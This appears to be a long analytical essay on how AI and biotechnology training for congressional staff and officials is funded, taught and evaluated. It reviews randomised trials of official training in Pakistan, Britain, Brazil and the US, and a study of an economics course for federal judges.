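Johns Hopkins and Princeton compete with Stanford. In July 2024, Johns Hopkins researchers met about 50 congressional staff in Washington, and Princeton had held sessions for Congress and federal agencies in the two months before, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). A session in Washington can reach more people for less money, but Wald refuses to hold the Stanford course there because people who fly in commit themselves to attending, while those who stay near home get called away.

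Teaching for legislators themselves has been less formal. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, planned at least nine forums at which experts would brief senators on AI. In 2025 members of both parties set up the Congressional Biotechnology Caucus, which had about 40 members by December. One of its leaders, Representative Chrissy Houlahan, said at its launch that many members of Congress had not taken a science class since high school (Hoover Institution (2025)). A caucus can organise briefings, but members don't have to attend.

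Training for agency officials can reach far more people. The AI Training Act, a US law from 2022, requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal employees who manage programmes, buy technology or test it. The office must update the course at least every two years. Online lectures suit a law like this because one speaker can teach thousands of people at once, though the organisers cannot easily tell who is paying attention. Britain's Evaluation Academy and a course for officials in Pakistan have also trained civil servants, but in using evidence rather than in AI or biology.

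The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) has proposed similar training for biology. Its draft *National Security Biotechnology Workforce Act* would have the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) set up yearly training at 14 named agencies, including the EPA, the Department of Agriculture and the State Department. OPM would have 360 days to start and would consult each agency about which employees had to attend.

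The compulsory material includes the science behind biotechnology and AI, their uses in health and farming, ethics, ways to reduce risks, and future trends. Each agency would adapt the course to its own work. Homeland Security staff, for example, would learn to handle biological samples safely and to stop illegal transfers of technology, while diplomats would study how biotechnology affects international policy.

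The bill's training is mainly for managers and supervisors, such as those who run research programmes or buy equipment. An EPA scientist who reviews engineered algae would not qualify automatically, though the head of the agency could add staff with similar duties. This may be sensible, because the scientist probably knows the basics already and the manager who signs the decision may not. But the training would do little for the shortage of specialist reviewers.

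The bill would authorise $50 million over five years, or about $714,000 a year for each of the 14 agencies. The training would end five years after it began. Under the draft, agencies would have to use the findings of a workforce needs assessment "required in section 3", but section 3 sets up the training and requires no such assessment. Without one, agencies would choose what to teach before they knew what their staff lacked. The commission counts 21 of its legislative provisions as signed into law, but 2026 is its final year, so others would have to get this bill corrected and passed.

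To assess the training, OPM would measure participation and collect feedback, both of which the AI Training Act requires.

### Why good feedback is weak evidence

The organisers' accounts of the boot camps rely on the same kind of evidence. Hoover quoted two unnamed participants from February, one of whom called the experience "substantive, practical". Stanford's 2023 account quoted a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee who left with a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks. Neither account reports test results from before or after the course.

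People can enjoy a course and learn little from it. A famous speaker with good stories about AI may get higher ratings than a statistician who explains why a test score is uncertain, even if the statistician's hour would be more useful to someone drafting a bill. Participants also cannot easily judge what a course has missed. An aide who has never heard of elicitation, for example, will not complain that a speaker left it out. Organisers who publish participants' comments will also tend to choose the favourable ones.

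A short test would be a better measure. Organisers could tell participants that a developer's model had answered only 10% of dangerous chemistry questions correctly, and ask what they would want to know before accepting that the model was safe. A good answer would include whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards and how hard they had tried to get correct answers from it. Participants could answer similar questions before the course, right after it and six months later. The last test matters most because aides may have forgotten the material by the time a legislator needs it.

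Even a real gain in knowledge may not improve policy, and the test doesn't measure whether it does. An aide may learn that 30 days leaves time for only one round of model testing, but the member may have already promised companies a short deadline. Another aide may handle AI for only a month after the course before moving to farm policy. A third may give advice that the member takes, but the bill may die in committee.

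A course could also improve policy without raising anyone's score, because participants meet specialists they can call later and staff from the other party who work on the same subject. An aide who remembers nothing about chips may still serve Congress well by knowing which professor to ask. To measure this, researchers would have to ask participants months later whom they had consulted and about what, and compare the answers with those of similar staff who had not attended.

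### What a trial with one class could detect

A lottery among applicants would be the obvious way to measure a boot camp's effects, but classes are so small that the estimate would be imprecise. Suppose 60 people apply, 30 get places by lot, and all 60 later take the same test. Even if the course had no effect, chance alone would typically make the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.26 standard deviations (the square root of 2/30).

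Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if luck would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here that requires a difference of about 1.96 × 0.26 = 0.51 standard deviations. But if the course's true effect were exactly 0.51, the trial would find a large enough difference only half the time, because the result would fall below 0.51 as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it must be larger by another 0.84 × 0.26. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is therefore about 2.8 × 0.26, or 0.72 standard deviations.

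In the earlier example, the course raised marks by half a standard deviation, a gain most teachers would be pleased with. A trial with 30 people in each group would miss an effect of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require 63 people in each group. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the same chance would require 392 in each group, and Stanford would need 16 years to train one group of that size at its present rate.

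Organisers can cheaply improve the odds of detecting an effect by also testing everyone before the course. Much of the variation in final scores comes from what people already knew, and the first test lets researchers adjust for that. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.72 to about 0.52. Organisers could also combine several years of lotteries. Five classes of 24, with an equal number of people in the comparison group, would lower the smallest detectable effect to 0.36 even without the earlier test, but the result would be an average over five somewhat different courses.

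One class might be enough to show that people had learned what the course taught, since three days of teaching could easily raise scores on that material by more than 0.72 standard deviations. Changes in how people do their jobs are likely to be much smaller and harder to detect. Suppose half of untrained aides ask a developer whether the testers removed the safeguards. A trial with 30 people in each group would be likely to detect the course's effect only if more than 80% of trained aides asked. A trial that measured the quality of the laws Congress passed would have very few laws to count.

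In a small trial, only a large difference counts as statistically significant. A boot camp may therefore have worked even if its trial found no significant effect, and a significant result that an organiser publishes probably overstates the true effect.

If Congress passed the biotechnology bill, OPM would be much better placed to measure the training's effect. It would have 14 agencies and far more managers than it could train at once, so it could choose by lot who went first and test both groups before the second group began. This would cost very little compared with $50 million, and it would be fair because nobody would permanently lose a place.

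### Trained staff leave, and lessons date

Congressional staff change jobs often. The 2026 booklet describes people who had moved between the House, the Senate, the State Department and other agencies, some more than once. The members they work for also leave. Of the 16 House staff on the final list for Stanford's 2024 course, three worked for representatives who were no longer in the House two years later: Anna Eshoo had left Congress, Raúl Grijalva had died and Adam Schiff had become a senator.

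If one in five trained staff left Congress each year, a rate invented for illustration, about half of a class would remain after three years. At that rate, a course that trained 24 people a year would never have more than 120 former participants working in Congress. That limit would rise only if the organisers trained more people each year or Congress kept its staff longer.

Whether a departure counts as a loss depends on where the person goes. Stanford reported in 2023 that former participants had taken leading posts at NIST and in the White House science office, and that one from the first year was in President Biden's cabinet. The government as a whole still benefited from whatever they had learned. An aide who left to lobby for an AI company would use that knowledge for the company instead. These appointments don't show that the course helped anyone's career, because ambitious staff are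 more likely to apply.

Some of what the courses teach goes out of date much faster than the rest. An aide who attended in August 2024 heard how developers build foundation models, and that explanation is still useful. Anything the aide heard about what the best models could do would have been out of date within months. Even CAISI's name was out of date about two months after the 2026 course ended. The basics of biology last longer. Cells will read genes the same way in ten years, although the price of making a gene will have changed.

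This is a good argument for spending the few technical hours on things that change slowly, such as how a test can mislead. It also counts against Stanford's decision to drop the introduction. To address the problem, the biotechnology bill would require OPM to update the training every year, and the same managers could return because the programme is annual. Stanford's application page lists no such refresher for former participants.

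### Who pays and who speaks

Critics of sponsored travel worry that staff learn about AI from companies with a stake in the law. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) describes trips in August 2025 on which staff attended conferences and toured companies with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Moore objected that the trips let executives and lobbyists make their case directly to staff, usually with no watchdog groups on the agenda.

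Wald replies to such concerns that a university teaches people, while a company such as Microsoft ultimately wants to sell products. Stanford can also draw on professors of law, medicine and political science. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a short summary of a press report, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the main funder of one boot camp and reports that Wald said his division takes no corporate money.

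The speakers are less independent of industry than the funding is. The 2026 booklet lists 39 speakers, not counting moderators and the official welcome. Four came from companies or investment firms: Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Andreessen Horowitz and Conviction. Nearly all the rest were at Stanford, but at least five of them also had ties to technology companies. For example, John Hennessy chairs the board of Google's parent company, and Fei-Fei Li runs her own AI company. The booklet lists these ties, so participants who read it could take them into account. Only one speaker, Deborah Raji, had a current post at a civil rights organisation.

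Staff have good reason to hear from industry, because few people outside it have trained a frontier model. This becomes a problem when no one present is competent to challenge a company's view. The session on business had three speakers, two from investment firms and one from Google DeepMind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then spoke at a dinner on American leadership in AI. Nvidia sells the chips that US export controls restrict, so it has a large financial stake in what Congress decides that leadership requires.

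Universities have interests as well. The welcome note in Stanford's booklet argues that lasting leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". This argument may be strong, but Stanford would gain if Congress accepted it. The 2026 list included staff from the House and Senate committees that decide federal spending, and the course took participants to SLAC, a laboratory that Stanford runs for the Department of Energy. House travel rules are also looser for universities. A sponsor must normally promise that no registered lobbyist will accompany the staff, but a university may answer that the question does not apply.

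Hoover mixes teaching and advocacy more openly. It held its half-day course in Washington during the launch of its report *Biosecurity Really*, which makes nine sets of policy recommendations. The speakers taught ideas from the report, and another 45 minutes of the February course went to it. Mike Kuiken, a fellow at Hoover, defended the Washington course by saying that Congress needs "practical biosecurity fluency, not just policy papers". But a participant with half an hour of introductory biology would find it hard to tell which parts of the report were settled science and which were Hoover's opinion.

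The February session on building DNA paired a Caltech biologist with James Diggans, who heads policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. Few people know more about how screening works in practice than someone in that job. Twist would also have to pay for any stricter screening Congress imposed, and it might gain if the rules burdened smaller rivals more. An independent specialist on the panel could have told the staff which of the company's claims other experts dispute.

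Organisers could measure this kind of influence as easily as they could measure learning. Before and after the course, they could ask participants a few policy questions in which the speakers' employers have a clear interest, such as whether the government should be able to block the release of a model. A shift towards the industry's position would not prove bias, because the industry's arguments might be good. But if the shift were much larger in years when only companies spoke on the subject, the choice of speakers would be the more likely explanation. Studies of American judges who took a privately sponsored economics course suggest that this influence is worth checking for.

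## Randomised trials of teaching and briefing officials

Researchers have run randomised trials with officials in Pakistan, Britain, Latin America and the United States. Some tested whole courses, while others tested something much cheaper, such as a single talk about one piece of research. Neither Stanford nor Hoover has reported assigning its boot camp places at random.

### An econometrics course for recruits in Pakistan

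Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, describe a trial with about 200 officials at an elite civil service academy in Pakistan. They call the officials "deputy ministers", which makes them sound more senior than they were. The officials had just entered the service through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year, and their average age was about 27. The World Bank blog post *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* mistook them for people well past the start of their careers and drew a lesson about continuing education from the trial, which is better evidence about training recruits.

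In October 2020 the officials chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an undergraduate introduction to econometrics (the statistics economists use to work out what causes what), and *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as the placebo. A lottery then decided which book each official got. Those who had chosen *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who had chosen *Mindsight* had a 15% chance of getting *Mastering 'Metrics*.

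Because of these unequal odds, a plain comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the book with the effect of wanting it, so the researchers adjusted for each official's choice. Suppose 100 officials choose each book. On average, 75 people get econometrics (60 who chose it and 15 who chose self-help), so 80% of them wanted it. Of the 125 who get self-help, only 32% wanted econometrics.

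Every official then wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group met online for about an hour and a half. The best essay writers gave a presentation, everyone watched a lecture by one of their book's authors, and a discussion followed. Because the meeting was so short, most of the learning must have come from the reading and writing. The academy does not normally let researchers assign its trainees at random, but its rules covered only on-site training, and everyone was at home because of the pandemic.

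About six months after the training, the officials trained in econometrics scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the others in the academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher in public policy. The academy set both assessments as part of its ordinary programme, so the researchers could not tailor them to the book. The research methods course covered hypothesis testing and regression, which the book also explains, so a large gain there is not surprising. The public policy course used case studies and past government decisions, so a gain there is better evidence that officials could use what they had read.

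Both estimates are imprecise. Allowing for chance, the true gain could plausibly be between about 0.45 and 1.15 in research methods, and between about 0.2 and 0.8 in public policy.

Scores for teamwork did not differ, and Mehmood and colleagues concluded that the course had not damaged it. They calculated that a trial of this size could detect an effect as small as 0.23 standard deviations, but the formula applied earlier to boot camps gives about 0.4 for two groups of 95. The range for teamwork runs from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.40, so the trial could not rule out a modest loss.

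Boot camp students are all volunteers, so it would help to know whether willing students learn more. Receiving the econometrics book produced a gain in research methods of about 1.0 standard deviation for officials who had asked for it and about 0.5 for those who had asked for the self-help book. In a trial this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even the second group learned something, which is encouraging for governments that make training compulsory.

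### Worm tablets or computer labs

In May 2021 the researchers asked the same officials to imagine being in charge of Kuchlak, a poor area of Balochistan, and to choose between treating all its schoolchildren for parasitic worms and putting a computer lab in every school, with enough money for only one. Officials of similar rank were actually facing this choice at the time.

The officials first guessed how much deworming raises a child's earnings 20 years later, and their average guess was about 5%. After choosing a project, they read a short summary of a randomised trial in which dewormed children went on to earn 13% more an hour. They then guessed and chose again.

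The officials who had studied econometrics moved their guesses towards 13%, while those who had read the self-help book hardly changed theirs. The share of trained officials who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%. This change came from people whose first guess had been below 13%, who learned from the summary that deworming had a larger effect than they had thought. Those who had guessed higher mostly kept their original choice.

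The officials' answers did not affect whether any child got a tablet or a computer. Officials may also have wanted to please the researchers, who had spent months teaching half of them that randomised trials are the best kind of evidence. To counter this, the researchers told all the officials that the research team suggested the computer labs, "given IT is the future". That makes it less likely that officials were simply obeying, though a perceptive official could still have guessed the purpose of the exercise.

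It is also unclear whether 80% was the better answer. The summary gave no trial results for computer labs. Treatment does little for a child without worms, but the summary didn't include how common worms were among the children in the trial, and nobody told the officials how common they were in Kuchlak. An official who switched had learned to respect trial evidence, but perhaps not to ask whether it applied to the case in hand.

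The officials also stated how much they would pay for different kinds of evidence. Before they saw the summary, those with the self-help book would have spent about 225,000 rupees of public money (roughly $1,500) on a randomised trial, and the econometrics group about 980,000. But the econometrics group offered about half as much as the others for local figures that simply compared schools with and without each project.

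Those local figures favoured computer labs, since test scores were 20% higher in schools with labs and 10% higher in schools with deworming. A trained official would suspect that the schools with labs were already richer, so discounting the figures was sensible. But the question already included the results, so it is hard to know what the officials thought they were paying for.

Better evidence came later, from the officials' actual work. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, a set of conference slides by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), reports that a year after the course the trained officials were twice as likely as the others to recommend government money for deworming, and recommended three times as much. They were no more likely to request money for renovating schools and orphanages, on which the researchers had given them no trial evidence, which suggests that the course had not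 merely made them readier to spend. The slides do not report how much money the finance ministry granted.

### How reliable the Pakistani results are

Researchers often register a trial publicly before it starts and list the outcomes they will measure. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and present one that improved by chance as the purpose of the study. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered this trial on 4 December 2022, more than two years after it began, and listed the funding requests as a main outcome. They already knew the result by then, because Mehmood (2022) had reported it that June in a conference abstract, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*.

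The late registration weakens some results more than others. The gain in research methods is more than four times its standard error, which is too large to be explained by choosing the best of twenty outcomes. The result on funding requests is more doubtful, because the researchers could have looked at many kinds of official decision and reported the one that fitted.

The 2021 draft also gives two different accounts of attrition, the loss of participants before the end of the trial. In one place it reports "essentially no attrition", because much of the data came from the academy's own records. In another it puts attrition at roughly 10%, which is closer to the tables. Of 213 officials, the analysis of assessment scores includes 190 and the analysis of payments for evidence includes 180, which leaves out 23 and 33 people. The draft's own check on dropouts implies fewer missing people, about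 19 and 13 at most. Gaps in the officials' background records might explain the difference.

The gains would shrink but not disappear even under an extreme assumption about the missing officials. Suppose half of the 190 got econometrics, and that all 23 missing officials did too but would have scored a full standard deviation below the self-help group's average. The gain in research methods would fall from 0.8 to about 0.45, and the gain in public policy would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2, a much less impressive result.

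The course counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and officials' results at the academy help decide their postings. The best essays also won vouchers worth up to $150. Both groups had the same incentives, so these did not make the comparison unfair, but the trial tested the course on officials who had strong reasons to take it seriously.

A second experiment was meant to test whether the results held for other officials. The researchers randomly assigned 230 tax officers to an econometrics course or a placebo course. Some officers also received a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax collection, while the rest received a study showing only a correlation. The main outcomes were how many officers adopted the letters and how much tax they collected. This would be a stronger test than the first experiment because it measures ordinary work and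 shows whether trained officials can tell good evidence from weak. The researchers registered the experiment before analysing the data, according to their slides from January 2023.

No result seems to have appeared since. In a CV, Mehmood (2024) listed the econometrics paper as submitted to a journal and mentioned an extension to "front-line public servants", but gave no findings. By mid-2026 Mehmood's website no longer listed the paper by name, though it mentioned four unnamed papers under review. Economics journals are slow, which may explain the delay. Another possible explanation is that the second experiment had disappointing results, in which case the published results make econometrics training look better than it is.

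### Five days of training for British specialists

Britain's Evaluation Academy is closer to a boot camp in length. It teaches civil servants to train their colleagues in evaluation, which means finding out whether a policy achieves what it should. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) reports a trial of the course held between 1 and 9 July 2025. The Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, randomly assigned nominees to either a place on the course or a waiting list, which served as the comparison group.

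The course took five days over two weeks. In the first week, experts taught each participant a few of the ten modules, on subjects such as experiments, value for money and how to plan an evaluation. In the second week, participants taught those modules to each other.

Compared with people on the waiting list, participants became about one point more confident, on a five-point scale, that they could deliver evaluation training. They also knew roughly eight more people across government who worked on evaluation. They scored somewhat higher on a knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

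The course was meant to train participants to teach evaluation, so departments could nominate only specialists who already had experience of it. The Task Force therefore expected only small gains in knowledge and made confidence and contacts its main outcomes.

The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. The Task Force planned to train 64 people. If the waiting list was the same size, the trial could reliably detect only gains in knowledge of about half a standard deviation or more, unless the analysis also used people's earlier scores, which would have let it detect smaller ones. The result is consistent with either a useful improvement or none.

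Officials with more to learn can gain a lot from a short course. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports on an online course in behavioural economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. A lottery decided whether each official took a seven-question test before or after the course. Those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. This design is easy to run because everyone gets the course, but people who drop out never take the later test, so the group tested at the end may be keener. Comparisons of the same person's scores before and after the course gave similar results, so dropouts probably don't explain the whole gain.

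Confidence is harder to interpret than a test score. Confidence in front of a class helps an evaluator who knows the subject, but a congressional aide who came home from an AI course more confident and no better informed might ask a developer fewer questions than before. Hakenes and Schnabel's model gives a reason for this worry, since the harm in it comes from regulators who act as if they understood. Participants also rated their own confidence, and people who have just spent five days on a course may feel they ought to have improved. The comparison group in the Pakistani trial took a course of its own, which guarded against this problem, but the waiting list in the British trial received no course.

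The finding on contacts applies more directly to boot camps, whose organisers often present networking as a benefit. Eight new contacts is plausible after several days with dozens of colleagues, and participants credited the in-person format and mixed groups. They also complained about the intense pace and slides with too much text. The trial did not establish whether participants later asked these contacts for help, or whether the colleagues they later trained learned anything.

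### Briefing mayors and congressional offices

Briefing officials on one finding takes far less time than a course meant to change how they judge evidence in general. Hjort and colleagues (2021) tested briefings in *How research affects policy*, which covers 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In their first experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They gave more weight to studies with large samples, which tend to be more reliable. They did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country, though this could affect whether its results applied in Brazil.

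In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which mayors to invite to a session on reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap policy that had worked elsewhere. Informing a mayor about this research made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Unlike the choice between worm tablets and computer labs, this outcome was a change in what governments actually did.

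The Brazilian result seems to conflict with the Pakistani one. Brazilian mayors acted on a briefing without a course in statistics, while Pakistani officials who had read the self-help book ignored the summary of the deworming trial. One likely reason is that the policies differ. A reminder letter costs little, needs no new staff and brings in money that the mayor can spend. Deworming competes with another popular project, and its main benefit comes 20 years later. The mayors also heard a presentation, while the Pakistani officials read a few lines on a screen. Officials may need training to act on inconvenient evidence but only a briefing to act on convenient evidence.

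Crowley and colleagues (2021) tried a third approach with the US Congress in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They recruited researchers who studied children and families, and nearly 100 congressional offices interested in the subject. They then randomly chose which offices to connect with researchers, who could answer questions and supply evidence as needed. Afterwards, those offices valued research more for understanding an issue than the comparison offices did, and their members introduced about 23% more bills that used the language of research.

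The participants in this trial most resemble the people who attend AI and biotechnology boot camps, and the trial measured something that legislators do. But a bill can mention research without using it well, for example by citing one convenient study or promising an evaluation that nobody will fund, and most bills never become law. The offices also gained access to someone who could judge evidence rather than learning to judge it themselves, so the results apply more to fellowships and advisory offices than to courses. A similar scheme for frontier AI would have fewer independent people to offer than one for child and family policy, where many university researchers have no product to sell.

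### Trials of teaching about AI

There appear to be no published trials of training officials to regulate AI or check a developer's safety claims, or of biology or biotechnology courses for officials. Two trials in Pakistan tested teaching officials about AI for other purposes.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) describes a trial in which a lottery sent some elite civil servants to workshops on AI. Those who attended became more willing to adopt AI, directed more money towards digitisation and got better ratings from citizens on an online platform, especially for land disputes. Officials exposed to "AI fairness activism" through a separate lottery became less willing to adopt AI, directed less money towards digitisation and got worse ratings.

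Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) registered what seems to be the same trial as *Training Policymakers in AI*, about two weeks before its planned start. The entry describes a workshop on 9 and 10 November 2021 for 300 officials. One group would hear about the benefits of AI for policy, another about its dangers, and a third would get no training. The later account describes two overlapping lotteries instead, so the researchers may have changed the design. Both versions measure how favourable officials are towards AI, and neither lists a test of whether they understand it.

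The results are therefore clearer evidence of persuasion than of learning. A workshop on the benefits of digitisation made officials keener on it, and the material on fairness made them more cautious. Neither reaction shows better judgement, because the right amount of digitisation depends on how well the systems work and what else the money could buy. A boot camp of a couple of days may be enough to change how officials spend public money, in whichever direction the speakers lean, which makes it more important to know who chose the speakers.

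The second trial was much larger. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of the country's total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that could search Pakistani laws and court rulings. The judges fell into three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in their own work. The course had six evening lectures of 90 minutes each, with practical assignments and a final project.
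- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, which covered machine learning and AI bias.
- 182 judges got the general course without JudgeGPT.

The first two groups had the same tool, so comparing them isolates the effect of the course content. Judges who took the tailored course used JudgeGPT four times as much as the other group. They asked it more often to improve or summarise text, which they could easily check, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where a chatbot is more likely to invent an answer. In this respect the course taught judges when to trust an AI system, which is the closest any of these trials comes to teaching the skill an AI regulator needs.

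Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. In a district with a typical number of these judges, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. This result is less certain than the one on usage because the lottery assigned individual judges, while the court records cover whole districts. About three quarters of the judges were in the first group, so the number in each district probably depended a good deal on how many had signed up, which was not random. The researchers compared changes over time, which accounts for lasting differences between districts but would not correct the result if courts with many keen judges were already speeding up.

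The design also changed. In February 2024 the researchers had split an initial 980 judges into two groups, one of which would wait for JudgeGPT, according to an April update to the plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024). They then randomised again, and the final study has three groups of very different sizes because the judicial academy had asked them to put more judges in the group with the tailored course. This is an ordinary compromise with a partner that wants its staff trained, but it left fewer than 200 judges in each comparison group.

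### What might carry over to a boot camp

The table compares what each trial changed. A dash means that the published results summarised here give no measure.

| Trial | Training or briefing | Knowledge | Confidence or attitudes | Choices or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometrics, Pakistan | Textbook, two essays and a class | Up 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations | Valued numerical evidence more | Choice of deworming up from 40% to 80%; funding requests doubled |
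| Evaluation Academy, UK | Five days in person | No significant gain | Confidence up one point out of five | Eight more contacts |
| Behavioural economics, Latin America and the Caribbean | Online course | Up 0.87 standard deviations | – | – |
| Reminder letters, Brazil | One briefing | Beliefs changed (separate experiment) | – | Use of letters up 10 percentage points |
| Researchers in Congress, US | Contact with researchers | – | Valued research more | About 23% more bills with research language |
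| AI workshops, Pakistan | Workshop, planned for two days | – | Keener to adopt AI | More money for digitisation |
| JudgeGPT, Pakistan | Nine hours of lectures, with assignments | – | More favourable to AI | Four times the usage of judges with a general course |

The large gains in knowledge came from officials who were new to the subject, and the British specialists gained little. Boot camp classes probably mix experienced staff with beginners, so the class average could hide a large gain among the beginners. Organisers who tested everyone on arrival could report the two groups separately.

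Boot camps require much less work than the Pakistani academy did. Its recruits read a whole textbook and wrote about 3,000 words for marks that could affect their careers. Congressional staff mostly listen, and nobody grades them. The gain of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations is probably near the most a short course could achieve, and organisers of a course without assigned work should expect a smaller one. Before the class met in March 2021, the reading and essays alone had raised officials' rating of numerical evidence by nearly one point out of five. Boot camp organisers could easily copy that part by assigning some reading and a two-page memo before participants fly to California.

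The results on choices are harder to carry over. The Brazilian mayors and the Pakistani officials had a definite finding and a simple action to take. An aide who has to decide whether 30 days is long enough for a government review of an AI model has no randomised trial to read, only a mixture of test reports, company claims and expert opinion. Respect for randomised trials would not help much, because the aide needs to know what would make a test result misleading, and none of these trials measured that knowledge.

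Among judges given JudgeGPT, those who attended general lectures on technology and law used it much less than those whose lessons were built around a judge's daily tasks. This comparison offers the most practical guidance, because AI boot camps consist largely of general lectures. An organiser could replace some of these with an exercise in which participants read a developer's safety report with known faults and write down what they would ask. A lottery could assign half of each class to the exercise and half to an extra lecture, so everyone could still attend. Testing both halves on another faulty report some months later would show which had learned to find the faults.

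## Studies that follow trained officials into real decisions

Most of the trials measured what officials knew, thought or chose within about a year of a course. Two American studies instead used public records to follow trained officials through years of ordinary work. One looked at federal judges who took a two-week economics course, and the other at state regulators who took a one-day finance course. Officials were not randomly assigned to either course, so the researchers had to find other ways to separate the effect of the training from the interests of the people who chose it.

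### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

In 1976 Henry Manne, a prominent figure in the law-and-economics movement, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges. Scholars in this movement treat legal rules as incentives and ask whether their benefits exceed their costs. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost its neighbours $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. On this view, a court should find the factory negligent for not having a sprinkler system that would have prevented the fire if the system would have cost $5,000 a year, but not if it would have cost $50,000 a year.

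The judges studied prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Early classes began at 9 a.m. six days a week and sometimes ended after 10 p.m. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. By the early 1990s almost half of working federal judges had attended.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) follows these judges back to their courts, using about 200,000 appeals from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in 2026. Chen also worked on the Pakistani econometrics trial.

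They used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a judge's decisions after the course with the change over the same years among colleagues on the same court who had attended earlier or would attend later. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so these judges should have had similar cases.

This comparison would mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing. A judge who had recently lost patience with regulators might have found an economics course appealing and would have voted against agencies more often anyway. The organisers reduced this problem by admitting judges first come, first served, rather than picking particular ones. From 1977 to the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Republican appointees were somewhat more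 likely to attend, but a judge's party did not predict the year they attended.

The queue helps less than a lottery would, because a judge who had suddenly become interested in economics could have applied early. Ash and colleagues also excluded judges who never attended from the main comparison, because those judges' decisions had been following different trends. As a result, the main estimates apply only to judges who wanted to attend, and they are most reliable for the first few years after the course.

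### What the judges did differently

Ash and colleagues measured economic language with software that scored how closely the vocabulary of each written opinion resembled a list of terms such as "transaction costs" and "externality" (a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders). In the six years after the course, judges' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.36 in the main analysis.

Appeal judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the EPA. In the lower courts, judges became about six percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. That is a large change for defendants, given that 44% of all sentences in the data included prison.

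The table shows how these results change when the researchers count cases differently, add later years, or expand the comparison to include judges who never attended.

| Change after the course | Main short-run estimate | Short run, every case counted equally | All years | All years, with judges who never attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language, in standard deviations | Up 0.36 | Up 0.10 (not significant) | Up 0.03 (not significant) | Down 0.06 (not significant) |
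| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 points | Down 1 point (not significant) | Up 17 points | Up 10 points |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | Up 7 points | Up 5 points | Up 4 points |

The course included statistics, but the judges did not use more statistical language in their opinions afterward, and may have used less. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, was grateful for the course's explanation of regression analysis, but the opinions as a whole show no sign that judges applied it more.

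### How far to trust these results

The result on agency votes depends heavily on how the researchers count cases. The main analysis gives each judge's year the same weight, so if one judge votes on a single labour case in a year and another votes on 20, the single vote counts as much as the 20 combined. If every vote counts equally, the short-run effect disappears. Allowing for chance, the plausible range then runs from a fall of about six points to a rise of about four, which rules out anything close to 16.

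Ash and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. They think the course had less effect in later years, when the courts had more cases. That seems a weak explanation for the agency votes. Of the 2,639 votes in the short-run analysis, 2,068 date from before 1987. The main estimate for those years is 16.5 points, barely above the 15.7 for the whole period. Perhaps the course changed many judges but few decisions, because it mainly affected judges who rarely handled such cases.

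The effect is also surprisingly large. On average, 87% of the votes in these cases went against the agencies, so a judge who started at that average could have risen by at most 13 points. If the estimate is right, the judges it is based on must have started lower, or their colleagues must have begun voting against the agencies less often.

Another doubt is that some judges may have attended the course because their views were already changing. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were turning against the agencies during the three years before they attended. This earlier trend disappears in several other versions, including one that lets each judge follow a separate trend, and the effect of the course remains. Still, Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this kind of selection.

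The language results have a different weakness, because the effect fades and is close to zero over all years. One possible reason is that economic language was spreading through law schools and the courts, so colleagues caught up. The course seems to have had its largest effect before 1987, when the ideas were less familiar. A second measure of economic language showed the opposite, with a clear effect over all years and an uncertain one in the short run.

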